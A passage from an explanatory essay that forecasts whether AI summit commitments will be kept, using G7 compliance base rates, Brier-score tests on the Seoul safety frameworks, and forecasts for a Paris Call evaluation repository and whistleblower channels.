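For a one-year question, the time adjustment is zero. The midpoints of the other three adjustments are −3, −2.5 and −10 percentage points, which lower the 71% base rate to about 55%. The worst cases together would give 29% and the best cases 82%, but the three errors are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction. If the errors are independent, their half-widths combine to √(9² + 7.5² + 10²), or about 15 points. The forecast is then 55%, with a range of 40% to 70%.

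That is barely better than a coin toss. The summit record rules out the cynical view that governments ignore nearly everything they sign, as well as the view that they are almost certain to follow through. A forecaster needs information about the particular promise to say much more.

### Testing the method on the Seoul frameworks

The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts by averaging the squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

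A forecaster using the Kananaskis average score as a base rate would have given each of the twenty Seoul signatories an 80% chance of publishing a safety framework. Twelve did, so the forecast's Brier score, where lower is better, would have been (12 × 0.2² + 8 × 0.8²) ÷ 20 = 0.28. That is worse than the 0.25 for giving each signatory a 50% chance. Using the full-compliance rate of 66% would have been slightly better, with a score of 0.24.

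The result depends heavily on what counts as publishing. METR's count of twelve leaves out IBM and Samsung, but an earlier edition, METR (2025), described their documents as similar to the frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists eight failures among the twenty signatories, so it must count both companies as failures. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a law firm's summary, says the companies were to release details of their thresholds before the French summit, which would be an even stricter test. The table gives Brier scores for four forecasts under five rules.

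| What counts as success | Result | 80% | 66% | 55% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any relevant document, all signatories | 14 of 20 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Framework by December 2025, all signatories | 12 of 20 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Framework by December 2025, original signatories | 10 of 16 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Framework by the deadline, original signatories | about 8 of 16 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
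| Framework with thresholds and both halting conditions | 6 of 20 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Someone making the forecast at Seoul in May 2024 could have considered only the original sixteen companies, since the other four joined three days before the Paris summit. If success means meeting the deadline, about half succeeded, and the 66% forecast scores worse than a 50% forecast. The closing date mattered a great deal because companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). A question that closed in December 2024 would have excluded most of them.

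The gap between 0.24 and 0.25 is also tiny. With 11 frameworks instead of 12, the 66% forecast would have scored 0.26, which is worse than 0.25. The twenty outcomes all concern one promise, so they are no more independent than eight governments' marks on one commitment. The test covers publication, which is the easiest part of what the companies promised. The Seoul result was known before anyone chose the adjustments, so this is not a clean test of the 55% forecast.

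A forecaster could have done better by checking which companies already had frameworks when they signed. *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did. Giving those three 100% and the other thirteen 50% would have scored 0.20 on the December 2025 count, compared with 0.24 for giving all sixteen 66%, and no other single base rate would have done as well.

### A public repository by the end of 2027

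The Paris Call's signatories set no date for the public repository of evaluation findings that they promised, and they named no organisation to run it. The text says only that the repository "could encompass" items such as testing protocols and risk assessments. A forecaster has to supply the missing details:

> By 31 December 2027, will the signatories of the Paris Call have opened a shared public repository of AI evaluation material?

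The answer is yes if, on that date, anyone can open the repository for free, the signatories or a body acting for them present it as the one promised in the Call, and it holds material from at least two governments and two companies. The signatories are those on the Dutch list of 10 November. Fixing the list matters because the Prime Minister of Canada's page describes the text as still open to endorsements.

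The G7 compliance rates don't fit this question well. Toronto analysts score each member's actions, but a repository either exists or doesn't, and a few energetic signatories could create it while the rest did nothing. A closer reference class is the seven AI promises that governments have had time to keep, most of which called for a joint product. Governments kept five of the seven. Adjusting that rate towards 50% gives an estimate of 67% if the adjustment is equivalent to adding two cases, half of them kept, and 59% if it is equivalent to adding ten.

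There is also one close precedent, the OECD's public reporting system for the Hiroshima code, which opened eight months after the Apulia summit. Such a system can continue without the leaders' attention. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that an update to the reporting framework came out around a G7 digital ministers' meeting in May 2026, although the leaders' texts from Evian the next month didn't mention the process.

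The OECD had staff for the job and a clear mandate, but the Paris Call provides neither. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science could take on the job, since the Call recognises its role in making evaluation results more accessible. A reasonable forecast is a 60% chance that some repository opens in time and a 45% chance (with a sensible range of 30% to 60%) that it also holds enough material to meet the rule. Both forecasts should rise sharply if the signatories name a host by the summer of 2027.

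### Whistleblower channels in four countries

The Call's governments also committed to offer channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks "without fear of legal or professional retaliation". This is a promise for each government to keep, so the G7 record fits it better. Four of the signatories are G7 members:

> By 31 December 2027, will at least three of Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom offer a confidential channel for reporting serious AI risks, with legal protection for those who use it?

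A country counts if, according to an official page, the channel accepts reports about AI from company employees, and a law in force forbids retaliation against them. A channel run by the European Union counts for France. Channels that existed before the Call also count, because the question is whether the protection exists, not whether the Call caused it.

The starting point for one government is again 71%. These four governments were typical at Kananaskis, where their full-compliance rates averaged 64%. The Call uses a strong verb and sets no deadline, which adds perhaps three points. Uncertainty about selection subtracts two or three points and the stricter rule subtracts about ten, leaving just over 60%. The promise of legal protection lowers the estimate further, because a government without a suitable law would have to pass one in little over a year. That suggests about 50% for each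 country, with a range from 35% to 65%.

If the four governments acted independently, the chance that at least three would succeed is 5 in 16, or 31%. Their results will probably be linked, as the Kananaskis marks were. With a correlation of 0.2, the chance rises to 37% under the beta-binomial, a standard model for linked yes-or-no outcomes, and the chance that all four fail rises from 6% to 14%. The range for each country gives a range of roughly 20% to 57% for the chance that at least three succeed.

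Before using any of these figures, a forecaster should check how many of the four countries already have a channel that meets the rule. If two do, only one of the other two needs to follow, and the chance is well above 37%. If none does and no government has introduced a bill by mid-2027, the chance is close to zero.

The developers' promise to implement mechanisms for shutting down their models would make a much worse question. The promise matters more for safety than a reporting channel, but it covers systems that run inside companies, and the companies didn't promise to publish evidence that the mechanisms work. A question about published descriptions would be easy to settle, but it would test what the companies disclose, not whether they can stop a model. As Stelling and colleagues found with the safety frameworks, vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do and to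 tell afterwards whether it kept its word.
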